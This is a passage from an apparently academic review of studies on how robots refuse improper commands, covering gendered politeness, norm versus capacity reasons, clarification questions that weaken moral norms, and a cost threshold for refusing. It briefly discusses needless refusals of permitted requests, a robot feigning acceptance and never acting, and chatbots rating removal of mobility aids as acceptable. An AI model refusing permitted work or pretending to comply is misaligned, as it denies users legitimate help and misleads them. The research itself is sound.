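These experiments raise an objection to proportionality, or at least to setting it by people's ratings. Suppose men like a female robot less when it rebukes someone. A designer who wants the robot to be liked will make the female-voiced version gentler and leave the male-voiced one as it is. People will then hear even more female voices that put up with bad behavior, which confirms the expectation that produced the ratings.

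Winkle and colleagues take this concern from *I'd Blush if I Could*, a UNESCO report that criticized digital assistants with female voices for being docile and too tolerant of abuse. They argue that designers should use female robots to challenge such expectations. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that sexism and gendered expectations of politeness cast doubt on the idea of an "optimally proportional" response.

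The same problem could affect the person making the request. Jackson, Williams and Smith say their results suggest the robot should have threatened men's face more. A robot that followed this advice would scold a man more sharply than a woman for asking to look in the same wallet. That would match what observers expect, but it would be unfair to the man and treat the woman as less responsible for what she does.

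One answer is that a robot that ignores people's expectations may seem rude, and if listeners dismiss it for that reason, its criticism won't do any good, however justified. In Korea, Chin and colleagues recommended that conversational agents respond to abuse with empathy and an apology, partly because these replies made the abusers feel guiltier. Jackson replies that an apology risks reinforcing the abuse. It also makes the agent appear to accept blame for the insult it received.

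The results on credibility suggest that a robot may lose little by breaking expectations, since Sara gained credibility by arguing with the student. But the robot was female in every video, so the videos don't show whether a male robot would have gained more from the same words. The participants were also onlookers, so Sara's credibility with them doesn't guarantee influence over the student.

The claim that polite robots entrench stereotypes is also a prediction. In the experiment with adults, the robot that declined to engage left people no more biased than the robot that argued. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants watched one short video, while the worry is about people who talk to deferential assistants every day for years.

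Another answer is to design the robot without a gender. That could help, but people tend to assign a gender to robots even when there are few cues, and Winkle and colleagues cite a suggestion that humanoid robots of ambiguous gender can seem more uncanny. Changing the robot's name or voice also wouldn't change the gender of the person making the request.

A designer could instead base the firmness on the request alone, using the same words whatever the robot's voice and whoever is asking. The simplest way would be to always give the formal refusal, but the firmness could also vary with the severity of the request. People might still find Alice ruder than Bob for saying the same sentence. The designer would then have to accept somewhat worse ratings for Alice, because softening only Alice's refusals would bring back the double standard.

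## Which reasons the robot should give

When Pepper tells the student "It's wrong!", it scolds the student and gives a reason for refusing. It could have refused just as firmly with a different reason, or with none. Hanson and colleagues illustrate the choice between reasons with an example in which Alice, who has forgotten her computer, asks Pepper to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his password. Bringing it would be wrong, and Pepper's arms are also too weak to carry it.

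A robot gives a *norm reason* when it says that the act would be wrong, and a *capacity reason* when it says that it is physically unable to do something. It can also refuse because of its role, because of the circumstances, or because it or the requester lacks the authority.

| Kind of reason | What Pepper could say | What Alice might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | "It would be wrong for me to help you break into Bob's laptop." | Pepper is strong enough to carry the backpack |
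| Capacity | "My arm motors are not strong enough for me to carry a backpack." | Pepper would bring it if it were stronger |
| Role | "I'm Bob's assistant, and a good assistant wouldn't do that." | A robot that didn't work for Bob could bring it |
| Circumstances | "Bob is using his laptop." | She can have it when he has finished |
| Authority | "Only Bob can let me move his things." | She needs to ask Bob |

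(The first two replies are from Hanson and colleagues, and the other three are made up.)

The capacity reason is probably the most misleading, because Alice may think that Pepper sees nothing wrong with her plan and ask it for help with the password instead. The norm reason is also misleading, because it suggests that Pepper can carry backpacks. That does little harm here, but it could matter if somebody later relies on Pepper to lift something heavy.

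Most reasons also suggest what would have to change for the robot to agree, which is often useful. Briggs and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a person told a Nao robot on a desk to walk forward. The robot replied that it couldn't, because there was no support ahead. The person promised to catch it, and it walked. But if Pepper refuses by saying its arms are too weak, Alice can ask a stronger robot instead.

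Briggs and colleagues want a robot to check its knowledge, physical ability, timing and the duties of its role before it checks whether a request is permissible. A robot that followed this order and reported the first problem it found would tell Alice about the problem with its arms, not about any ethical objection. Hanson and colleagues point out that roboticists have often chosen whichever explanation is shortest or quickest to identify, which could have the same result.

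### Wrong, or too difficult

In Hanson and colleagues' experiment with the cup and the sleeping Gabbie, every request was both improper and hard for the robot. After each request, participants watched the Nao refuse in four ways and picked the refusal they liked best. All four began "I cannot do that". One gave no reason, and the other three gave a norm reason, a capacity reason or both.

The reasons varied with the request. In the norm reason, the robot called the act "kind of wrong" for the empty cup and "really wrong" for the hot coffee. In the capacity reason, it gave its chance of failing to hit her accurately, from 10% for pushing the cup to 100% for throwing it.

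The 97 participants chose three times each, which makes 291 choices.

| Preferred refusal | Empty cup | Water | Hot coffee | Push | Drop | Throw | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm reason alone | 42 | 42 | 48 | 47 | 40 | 45 | 132 |
| Norm and capacity reasons | 42 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 47 | 42 | 126 |
| Capacity reason alone | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| No reason | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

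About 89% of the choices (258 of 291) included the norm reason, and 48% included the capacity reason. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action made a noticeable difference. For both, the data are more than 7,000 times as likely with no effect as with one. That figure is inexact because it treats the 291 choices as independent, although each person made three. But the columns are so similar that the conclusion hardly depends on it.

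The similarity may have arisen because participants settled on a favorite after the first request and picked it again twice. Looking only at first choices would help to check this.

### Four hypotheses, and a fifth

Before the experiment, Hanson and colleagues set out four competing hypotheses about what people want:

- *Maximal informativity*: always give both reasons.
- *Relative informativity*: give only the reason that counts more heavily against the request.
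- *Primacy of normativity*: always give the norm reason, and add the capacity reason only when the task is very difficult.
- *Primacy of capacity*: always give the capacity reason, and add the norm reason only in some cases.

The second and fourth possibilities clearly fail. If people wanted only the weightier reason, many would have preferred the capacity reason alone when the robot had no chance of throwing the cup accurately, but only five of 97 did. If they always wanted the capacity reason, more than half of the choices would have included it.

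Hanson and colleagues conclude that the results partly support the other two, but this overstates the evidence for both. Maximal informativity predicts that nearly everyone will want both reasons, but only 43% of the choices were for both. Primacy of normativity predicts that people will want the capacity reason more often as the task gets harder, but 42 people included it for pushing, 50 for dropping and 47 for throwing, which is no real trend.

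The claim shared by both hypotheses, that the robot should always give the norm reason, still holds. The participants who wanted only that reason, even when the throw was impossible, fit a fifth hypothesis that wasn't on the list, that the robot's abilities are irrelevant.

Hanson and colleagues advise designers to always include the norm reason and to include the capacity reason selectively. Their results don't show when to include the capacity reason, because the preference didn't depend on how hard or how wrong the act was. It may depend on the listener, and they suggest looking at people's attitudes to robots, personality and politics.

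Some features of the experiment may have made the capacity reason less attractive. Participants had already read how difficult each action was for the Nao, so the reason told them little new. It was also poorly worded. A 10% chance of missing Gabbie is a weak reason to refuse, and a robot that mentions it sounds mainly concerned with whether it would hit her.

### Arguments about mentioning the robot's limits

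Participants explained their choices, and one of the researchers sorted the answers into themes. Some who wanted the robot to give only the norm reason said it was the reason that mattered and nothing else needed explaining. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it throws liquid at people. Others thought this refusal was the most human because it showed concern for Gabbie.

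One argument from people who wanted both reasons was that a robot should always explain its reasoning in full, since this makes it easier to oversee. Another was that giving both is safer, because a person who learns that the robot can't throw accurately will know not to ask it to throw something away. Some also expected the capacity reason to discourage the requester from asking again, since there would be no point.

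The argument about discouragement is the weakest, because the requester can still pick up the coffee and throw it. Adding a second reason can also weaken the first. If a friend refuses to drive you to a robbery because robbery is wrong and because their car is being repaired, you may wonder how much the first reason mattered to them.

The arguments about oversight and safety are better, but they don't require the robot to describe its limits in the refusal itself. It could give the norm reason first and mention its aim if the requester asks, or when someone wants a can thrown in the trash. That might satisfy both groups, though participants weren't offered that option.

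The capacity reason also has the advantage of being tactful, like "I don't have the answer key" in the exam room. Observers chose the capacity reason alone only 13 times, which suggests that few of them value that tact when the request is to throw things at someone asleep. They might value it more for a milder request, such as the one for a game hint. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that participants generally thought all the requests they tested were wrong, and that milder ones need testing.

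### The reasons people wrote themselves

The experiment with written scenarios by Wen and colleagues seems to point the other way. Of the 76 participants who opposed complying and wrote a reply for the robot, 19 gave no reason. Among the other 57, 32 cited the circumstances and 12 a role, while only eight used explicitly normative words. Seven cited a lack of authority, and eight gave reasons of some other kind. (Some replies contained more than one kind, so the counts add up to 67.)

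When people could write anything, few wrote that the act was wrong, which is surprising if they want a robot to say so. The scenarios are part of the reason.

| Request | Circumstances | Role | Norm | Authority | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order Robin carrot cake | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dispense Tim's medication again | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give an exam answer | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hide a meeting from Alex | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
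| Have Riley knock over a monitor | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Turn off a professor's laptop | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Assign more tasks to Sean | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change a teammate's peer evaluation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

(These counts come from a graph, which shows seven "other" reasons where the text gives eight.)

More than half of the reasons based on circumstances (17 of 32) come from the cake and pharmacy scenarios. Those requests are more like mistakes than wrongdoing, and the useful reply is to point out the fact that the requester has overlooked. Changing the peer evaluation is more plainly dishonest, and in that scenario normative words were the most common and nobody cited the circumstances. The numbers for any one scenario are tiny, but people seem to use moral language when the request is a moral matter.

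The results also depend on how the reasons were coded. Wen and colleagues counted a reason as normative if it contained words such as "unethical", "rules" or "unfair". They coded "That is not appropriate" and a worry about workers' safety as "other", and "I'm not allowed to do that" as authority, though all three could express a moral objection. A statement of the circumstances can express one too. "You're taking an exam" contains no moral word, but it works as a reason only because people know the rule about exams.

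Hanson and colleagues used a broader idea of a norm reason. Their norm reason named the effect on Gabbie, such as harm or distress, and then called it wrong. If a participant in the other study had written only the first half, Wen and colleagues might well have classified it as "other". Nobody knows which half mattered to the people who chose this reason. A version of the cup experiment could test this by having the Nao say "That would burn Gabbie" in one video and "That would be wrong" in another.

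The two studies also offered different options. Participants in the cup experiment couldn't choose a role or the circumstances. In the scenario study, participants first chose from a list that offered the robot's role, the context or both, but not the norm, and this may have shaped the replies they then wrote.

In the scenario study, the answers depended heavily on the format. When participants picked from the list, 67 of the 100 wanted the robot to mention its role (23 chose the role alone and 44 chose both). When they wrote their own replies, only 12 of the 57 who gave a reason mentioned a role, perhaps because a fuller explanation is easier to approve than to write.

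The two results therefore mostly don't conflict. Both are compatible with people wanting the robot to say what makes the request a bad idea, which is sometimes a fact and sometimes a principle. It is still unclear whether the robot must also use the word "wrong".

People may not feel strongly about which reason the robot gives. In 64 of 100 cases, GPT-4's top choice of refusal cited a different factor from the one the participant chose, but this mismatch didn't seem to make people find the refusal less appropriate. The data were nearly four times as likely if the mismatch had no effect as if it had one.

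### Appealing to a role

Confucian role ethics gives some philosophical support for reasons based on the robot's role. It holds that moral duties come from a person's roles and relationships, such as those of a teacher or a friend, and that people should help each other live up to them. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams (2022) describe software they wrote to generate refusals based on such duties, and they test the refusals on 120 people online.

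Each participant watched four videos, set in an office, an exam room, a machine shop and a conference room. The robot refused without giving a reason, or it cited the context, a role, or both. Participants then rated how far they trusted it, how intelligent it seemed, and whether they understood how it made decisions.

Refusing with any reason was better than refusing without one. The evidence was strongest for understanding, where the Bayes factor for each comparison with the bare refusal was above 200,000. But the best reason depended on the setting.

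In the office, someone asked the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash. Participants found the robot more reliable when it said that Riley was its supervisor than when it said that it was in the workplace (Bayes factor 206). The result was reversed in the exam room, where they found the robot more reliable when it said that the student was taking an exam than when it said that a good teacher should not give students answers (Bayes factor 33). In the machine shop, where the request was to fetch Sam's toolbox, the two kinds of reason did about equally well. In the conference room, where the robot refused to hide information from a friend, the choice of reason made no clear difference.

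The weaker reason in each pair may have done worse because it didn't explain the refusal. People can reasonably ask someone to take out the trash in a workplace, and good teachers often give students answers outside exams. This explanation is simpler than the idea that people dislike a robot teacher asserting its authority. Wen, Han and Williams considered that idea and rejected it because participants didn't object when the robot cited its role and the exam together.

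Participants also learned from the robot's reply that Riley was its supervisor. In a real office everyone would already know this, so the role-based reason might seem as empty as the one about the workplace.

Role reasons can also imply that too much is allowed. If the robot says that a good teacher wouldn't give out answers, the student may conclude that a robot classmate could. Wen, Han and Williams warn that reasons based on circumstances can do the same. A robot that refuses to steal because moving around would be noisy during quiet hours seems to have no objection to stealing at other times. They propose that a robot should work out what its reason implies about other situations before it speaks.

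Every reply that gave a reason in this experiment also said what the robot or a good teammate "should not" do, so the experiment doesn't compare a role with a plain norm. Wen, Kim and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*. The difference is roughly between saying that obeying would violate a rule and saying that a good teammate wouldn't obey. In four experiments with 316 participants in total, they found signs that role-based language works better when people also have an opportunity to reflect on ethical principles. But they studied how well a robot's words encourage people to follow the norms of a role, not which refusal an observer would choose.

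### Justifications, trust and blame

The reason a robot gives can also affect how people judge the robot for its decision. Researchers distinguish an explanation, a statement of what caused the robot to act, from a justification, a statement of the norm or value the action upheld. If Pepper refuses to look in the wallet, "My software flagged your request" may be an accurate explanation, but a justification would be "What's in her wallet is private."

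Malle and Phillips (2023) studied robots in moral dilemmas, where both acting and not acting may violate a norm. According to Hanson and colleagues, robots that justified their choice with a normative principle kept people's trust and were blamed less, but correct causal explanations didn't have this benefit.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,596 participants, far more than in any study of refusals described so far. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. These people apparently blamed the robot for that choice but still considered it competent to make trustworthy decisions.

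How the robot phrases its justification may matter as well. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) asked people about a robot that answered questions such as why it hadn't left a store while holding everything. People found the answers from the researchers' system easier to understand than those from two alternative versions (p < 0.001 for both). The version also affected how much they trusted the robot to obey norms "in a principled way" (p = 0.005), although the system's advantage over one alternative was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

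These results also favor the norm reason, but they measure how a reason affects trust and blame, while the cup experiment measured which reason people pick. A refusal resembles a small dilemma, since the robot upholds one norm by breaking another, the expectation that it will help. But the comparison is limited, because a dilemma has a serious case for either choice, and hardly anyone would need to be told why the robot refused to scald Gabbie.

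The hint in the Battleship game is a better candidate, because people disagree about whether Pepper should give it. A sentence about being fair to both players might keep the trust of viewers who think Pepper is wrong to refuse, whereas "I can't do that" would lose it. The same sentence could also keep people's trust even when the robot is wrong, for example when it refuses ordinary coaching as if it were cheating.

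## How a robot's answer changes what people find permissible

If someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot knows two people called Sean, it might ask, "Would you like me to punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey?" The robot hasn't agreed to anything, but most listeners would assume it is willing to punch one of them. Jackson and Williams use this example in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* to raise the worry that people may misjudge the robot and may also start to find the act itself more acceptable.

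### How a harmless question goes wrong

A robot that understands speech typically handles a command in stages. It turns the sound into text, parses the text into a logical form, and works out what the speaker wants ("Can you get the ball?" is usually a request for the ball). It matches each phrase to a person or an object, and only then checks whether the command is permissible.

In the systems that Jackson and Williams examined, the robot asked for clarification as soon as a phrase had two possible matches. This saves time and usually does no harm, since asking "the red cup or the blue cup?" is less trouble than fetching the wrong cup. But the robot asks before it checks whether the request is permissible, so even a robot with a firm rule against hurting people could ask which Sean to punch.

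*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* explains the listener's reaction with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice held that people who are cooperating ask only for information that is relevant and needed. If the robot were going to refuse in any case, it wouldn't need to know which Sean was meant, so listeners assume it won't refuse. A later refusal only partly corrects that assumption. A robot that asks "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" and then says it cannot punch Alice leaves open whether it would punch Bob.

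That is enough to make people misjudge the robot, but it takes more to change their own opinion of the act. Jackson and Williams argue that people learn norms partly from what others in their community do and tolerate, and that people treat talking robots as members of that community. A robot that seems willing to punch someone would then weaken the norm against punching, much as a willing human would. This effect on the norm is less obvious than the misjudgment, because a listener could instead decide that the robot is defective.

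### Two computers and an ambiguous order

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested both steps with a written scenario. They asked 47 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a robot with basic ethical training standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants answered three questions on scales from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left or the right one, and answered the same questions again.

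| Question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.38 | 3.83 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| Would the robot comply if you asked? | 4.15 | 5.17 |

Participants' own ratings of how permissible the act was rose by almost a point and a half but stayed just below the midpoint of 4, so on average they still leaned toward calling it impermissible. They also disagreed widely. The standard deviation grew from 1.85 to 2.38, which is more than an even spread across the scale would give, so the answers must have bunched toward the two ends. Some people probably changed their minds completely while others didn't change them at all.

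Everyone read the same exchange, so the ratings might have risen only because people answered the same questions twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and 29 imagined telling it to inspect the computer. In both versions, the robot asked which computer they meant.

Jackson and Williams made the same comparison using videos of Pepper, with 58 participants, 29 in each group. In the first video, a person asks Pepper whether Dan's experiment is still running, and Pepper says that one of the computers has been running it all night. Participants rated whether it was permissible for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, and whether Pepper would think so. In the second video, the person told Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asked whether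 to choose the left or the right one. Participants then gave both ratings again.

| Experiment | Ratings compared | Bayes factor, robot's opinion | Bayes factor, participant's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 47 people | Before and after "destroy" | 1,319 | 1,069 |
| Text, 60 people | Change after "destroy" and after "inspect" | 9,398 | 107 |
| Video, 58 people | Change after "knock over" and after "inspect" | 331 | 310 |

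The video experiment also gives effect sizes. Participants' own ratings rose by 1.03 standard deviations more in the group that heard "knock over" than in the group that heard "inspect", with a 95% credible interval from 0.49 to 1.60. For their ratings of the robot's opinion, the difference was 1.04 and the interval ran from 0.45 to 1.61. (One caption gives that last limit as 1.51, but 1.61 is more plausible because it makes the interval nearly symmetrical.)

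If the changes in ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.03 means that a randomly chosen person who heard "knock over" will show a larger rise than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 77% of the time. With no effect, it would be 50%. The ends of the interval correspond to 63% and 87%, so the effect is probably large but could be fairly modest.

Jackson and Williams don't report effect sizes for their text experiment, but it was almost the same size as their video experiment, so the Bayes factors allow a rough comparison. The text seems to have changed people's view of the robot more than the video did, and their own view of the act slightly less.

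The video experiment repeated the text result. Jackson and Williams compared two predictions for the new data, one based on the effect in the text experiment and the other on no effect. The data were about 2,100 times as likely under the first prediction for participants' own opinions, and about 1,800 times as likely for the robot's. The repeat was inexact because participants in the video experiment watched somebody else give the order instead of imagining giving it themselves.

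Jackson and Williams suggest that onlookers may therefore be as easily influenced as requesters. The evidence for this is weak. Among people who encountered the wrongful command, the Bayes factor for a difference between text and video was 0.3, which favors no difference by only about 3 to 1.

### Whether the robot's question was responsible

The control group heard a different command as well as a different reply, so the command alone might have raised the ratings, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. The person in the video is polite and seems to work in the laboratory, so viewers may have assumed there was a good reason to knock the computer over.

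Research on people makes this possibility harder to dismiss, because how someone raises an improper idea can affect how others judge it. Participants in Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) associated indirect speech with greater moral permissibility. The paper gives the example of a driver who asks a police officer whether there might be a way to settle things without the paperwork. The command to Pepper was blunt, but people could also have taken it as a sign of what was acceptable.

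In his thesis, Jackson suggests asking the first set of questions after the person's command and just before the robot's reply. Any later rise could not come from the command, but it could still come from participants guessing what the researchers expected. People who heard "knock over" might have thought they were supposed to change their answers, whereas people who heard "inspect" learned nothing relevant between the two sets of questions and had no reason to change theirs.

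It's also unclear what the participants changed their minds about. They may have decided that damaging important equipment is acceptable, or that these computers weren't important. In the second case, their norm against damaging important equipment would be as strong as before. The second explanation is less likely in the text experiments, which stated that the computers were important. Researchers could check by asking participants afterwards how important the computers were, or whether it would be permissible for Pepper to knock over a different computer down the hall.

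### Checking before asking

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* proposes that a robot check which meanings of a command are permissible before it asks for clarification. When a command has several possible meanings, the software simulates each one in a copy of the robot's model of the world. It rejects any meaning that involves a forbidden action, leads to a forbidden state, or is beyond the robot's abilities. The robot's next step depends on how many meanings are left.

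The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated robot, two notebooks and two vases. They forbade the robot from destroying anything or picking up the fragile vase.

| Command | Acceptable meanings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | 2 | Asks whether the person means the green one or the red one |
| "Get the vase" | 1 | Says that it assumes the person means the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and fetches the plastic one |
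| "Destroy the notebook" | 0 | Says that it cannot destroy either notebook because destroying is forbidden |

Under the middle rule, the robot guesses what the person meant, so it may fetch the wrong vase if there is a third one it can't see. The researchers accept this risk because the action has already passed the check, and they suggest that the robot ask for confirmation when a mistake would be serious.

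A bigger limitation is that the check depends on the robot's list of forbidden actions and states. The list lets the robot refuse an order to steal a cash box, but a thief would be more likely to say "bring me the cash box." To refuse that, the robot would need information about who owns the cash box and who is allowed to have it.

To evaluate the method, the researchers showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, a person arrives at an empty office, decides that working alone deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green cash box or the red one. In the other, it gives the new software's reply, that it cannot steal either one because stealing is forbidden.

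Participants who heard the refusal found it less permissible for Pepper to steal the cash box (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much less inclined to think that Pepper would find it permissible (Bayes factor 12,924). They also rated Pepper as more intelligent (Bayes factor 798) and its reply as more appropriate (Bayes factor 7,691).

This is the best evidence that the robot's answer matters, because the request was the same in both videos. But the effect on people's own opinion looks smaller than in the experiment with the computers. The researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they predicted, which roughly doubles the Bayes factor, so a test in both directions would have given about 9. That suggests a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, if the groups were equal in size and the software used its default settings.

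Participants gave no ratings before the reply, so the question about the two boxes may have made theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have made it seem less so. The researchers claim only that their method either reinforced the norm against stealing or at least did not weaken it.

The video with the question also ends too early for participants to see a refusal. A robot with a rule against stealing would refuse as soon as the person chose a box. The researchers expect that a refusal at that point would reduce the difference in tolerance of theft but not eliminate it. They may be right, but people who heard the whole conversation might end up no more tolerant than people who heard an immediate refusal.

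### Why the wording of a refusal made no difference

These results seem to conflict with the experiment on the hint and the wallet, in which Jackson and colleagues found that permissibility ratings were about the same whichever reply Pepper gave. They attribute this to both replies signalling that Pepper was unwilling. One of those replies was also a question, but it asked whether the student should be making the request, which suggests that Pepper would rather not comply. Asking which computer to knock over suggests that Pepper is ready to do it.

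The results are consistent with each other if people respond to whether the robot seems willing. With the cash boxes, ratings differed between the reply that signalled willingness and the one that didn't.

I think this is the most likely explanation, but the experiments also differed in how many replies each participant heard. Participants in the hint and wallet experiment rated each request twice, once after each reply, and some may have repeated their first rating to be consistent, which would hide a real effect of the wording. Participants in the cash box experiment heard only one reply, so they had no earlier rating to match.

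The explanation also applies to capacity reasons, which leave open that the robot would comply if it could. If apparent willingness matters, people who hear that Pepper's arms are too weak to carry Bob's backpack should find taking it more permissible than people who hear that taking it would be wrong. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same request and one randomly chosen reply: a capacity reason, a norm reason, a rebuke, or a question about which object to take. Comparing these groups with one that heard no reply would show whether each reply raises or lowers permissibility ratings.

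### Ratings and behavior

Participants in all of these experiments gave their final ratings moments after reading or watching a very short exchange. The first text experiment took 4.2 minutes on average. Nobody knows whether the change in opinion lasts until the next day or carries over to another room or another robot. Jackson and Williams also ask whether the number of people present matters, and whether a voice assistant without a body would have the same influence.

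The researchers also note that their findings rest entirely on survey responses. A person whose permissibility rating rises from 2 to 4 may still never knock over a computer or ask a robot to do it. All four experiments come from the same laboratory and use similar questions, so their agreement is weak evidence of how people would behave.

Behavior is hard to study because researchers can't ethically make participants request something they believe is immoral. Researchers could instead give participants a small temptation to cheat. Participants would first overhear a robot either refuse to inflate somebody's score or ask which score it should inflate. They would then report their own score on a quiz, with a small payment for each correct answer. If those who heard the robot ask overstated their scores more often than those who heard it refuse, the robot's answer would have changed what people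 do.

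## How ratings could set a rule for refusing

Designers could use observers' ratings to decide what a robot should refuse. The argument would go like this:

1. A robot should follow the norms of the community it works in.
2. Observers' ratings show what those norms are.
3. Observers rate it as impermissible for the robot to carry out this request.
4. Therefore, the robot should refuse.

Researchers in the field already rely on parts of this argument. Jackson assumes that robots should not follow immoral commands. Briggs and colleagues want robots to put the standards of an organization or society above the intentions of the person giving the order, and a survey is an obvious way to find out what those standards are. A survey also seems fairer than letting a few engineers decide. But each of the argument's three premises is open to objection.

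### Whether to follow the community's norms

Communities can have bad norms. If most people in a town want to keep a minority out of the public pool, a robot attendant that follows local opinion will turn the minority away. A milder case of the same problem is observers' biased expectations of how polite male and female robots should be.

Majorities can also overlook a harm they never suffer. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots to judge a list of tasks for a robot. One task was to take away people's mobility aids, with no mention of permission, and all four rated it acceptable. Azeem and colleagues point out that many wheelchair users compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs. People who have never needed a wheelchair might make the same mistake as the chatbots, and they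 would easily outvote people who have needed one.

The best reply is to let ratings add to what a robot refuses but not remove protections people already have. Law and basic rights would set a minimum, so the attendant couldn't exclude anyone however the town voted, and ratings would settle smaller matters such as hints in board games. This limits the damage an unjust majority can do. But somebody still has to decide what the minimum includes, and they can't use ratings to do it, because the minimum is meant to overrule ratings.

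It is also unclear which community's norms should count, since norms vary between cultures and even between buildings on the same street. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had AI models write rules for robots, including one against touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule would severely limit most robots, but it might suit a hospital that wants a person present at all times. The researchers conclude that no single set of rules fits every setting.

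For the hint in the Battleship game, the relevant community may be just the two players. If both are happy for Pepper to give hints, the opinions of 58 strangers hardly matter.

### Whether ratings reveal norms

Most of the ratings in this field come from paid online workers or people at one university. This is the easiest problem to fix, since researchers can recruit other people. In a care home with 40 residents, the staff could ask nearly everyone. They would need to make a special effort to include residents with dementia, who can't easily fill in a survey but may depend on the robot most.

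A better sample would still consist of observers, who aren't affected by what the robot does. Someone who says that Pepper shouldn't give the hint doesn't go on to lose the game, and someone who sees no harm in looking in the wallet doesn't own it. This distance may make observers fairer judges of whether looking is wrong than the student who wants to know about the money. But people who live with the robot know more about how much trouble a needless refusal causes than people who watch it for half a minute. Designers could therefore ask observers how wrong a request is, and ask users how much trouble it causes when the robot refuses needlessly.

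Averages can hide disagreement. Opinions about the hint, for example, spread across the whole scale. Researchers can show this by reporting the spread. But a norm is a *shared* standard, so if opinion is evenly split, there may be no norm for the robot to follow. Designers then can't use the argument to decide about the hint and need some other basis, such as letting the players choose.

A robot can also change the ratings, since people seem to find an act more permissible after a robot appears willing to do it. If a company surveyed its customers every year and relaxed its robots' rules to match, the robots' greater willingness could make customers more tolerant, and the next survey would then justify relaxing the rules again.

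The company could avoid this by surveying people who have never heard a robot respond to such a request, but they will be hard to find if robots become common. Norms have always changed as people watched what others did, but a robot's influence is different because the company writes its replies and may profit if it rarely refuses.

### Whether the ratings cover this request

People rate one request in one scene, but a robot will hear thousands of others. Azeem and colleagues describe a person who tells a robot to show somebody a photo and promise that things will be safe once that somebody pays $200. In an office, this sounds like blackmail. In an art gallery, it could be an offer to hold a picture for a buyer. People who are given only the sentence will rate whichever scene they imagine.

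No survey can cover every combination of request and setting, so it will often be unclear whether the ratings apply to a request the robot receives. The rule for refusing also needs to account for the consequences of getting this wrong.

### A threshold for refusing

Suppose that a robot can only comply or refuse. Let *p* be the probability that complying is wrong, *W* the cost of complying when it is wrong, and *R* the cost of refusing when complying would have been fine. The unit doesn't matter as long as *W* and *R* use the same one. The expected costs are:

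- if the robot complies: p × W
- if the robot refuses: (1 − p) × R

Refusing is better when pW is greater than (1 − p)R. Adding pR to both sides gives p(R + W) > R, so the robot should refuse when

p > R / (R + W)

Here is how the rule would work for Pepper's two requests. No study has measured these illustrative numbers, although the 0.5 for the hint reflects how evenly opinion was spread.

| Request | p | W | R | Expected cost of complying | Expected cost of refusing | Threshold | Decision |
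|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | Don't refuse outright |
| Look in the wallet | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | Refuse |

Disagreement about permissibility affects *p*, while severity affects *W* and therefore the threshold. If people were as divided about the wallet as they are about the hint, *p* would fall to 0.5, but Pepper should still refuse because the threshold is only 0.2. If the students were playing for prize money, the *W* of a hint might rise from 1 to 8, and Pepper should then refuse to give one even if opinion was still evenly split.

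When *p* is exactly 0.5, the rule reduces to comparing *W* with *R*, so the decision about the hint depends entirely on the assumption that a needless refusal is worse than an improper hint. If the values of *W* and *R* were swapped, the threshold would be 0.33 and Pepper should refuse. The decision about the wallet is much more secure, because *R* would have to exceed 72 for complying to be the better choice.

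A real robot has more than two options. Pepper could ask both players whether hints are allowed. If the interruption carries a penalty of 0.3, asking is better than giving the hint (0.5) or refusing (1.0). For the wallet, the penalty for refusing is only 0.2, so Pepper should refuse without asking. Briggs and colleagues warn against another option, which is to appear to accept a request and then never carry it out. This is deceptive, and it leaves people with a false idea of what the robot will do.

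### Problems with the costs

Ratings of severity are a poor choice for *W* because they rate the request, not compliance with it. Suppose the pharmacy robot's records are unclear and it thinks there is a 30% chance that Tim has already had his medication. The pharmacist has done almost nothing wrong by asking, so a designer who relied on severity might set *W* at 1. With *R* at 2, the threshold would be 0.67 and the robot would dispense the dose. If the designer instead set *W* at 50 to reflect the danger to Tim, the threshold would drop to 0.04 and the robot should wait until somebody has checked.

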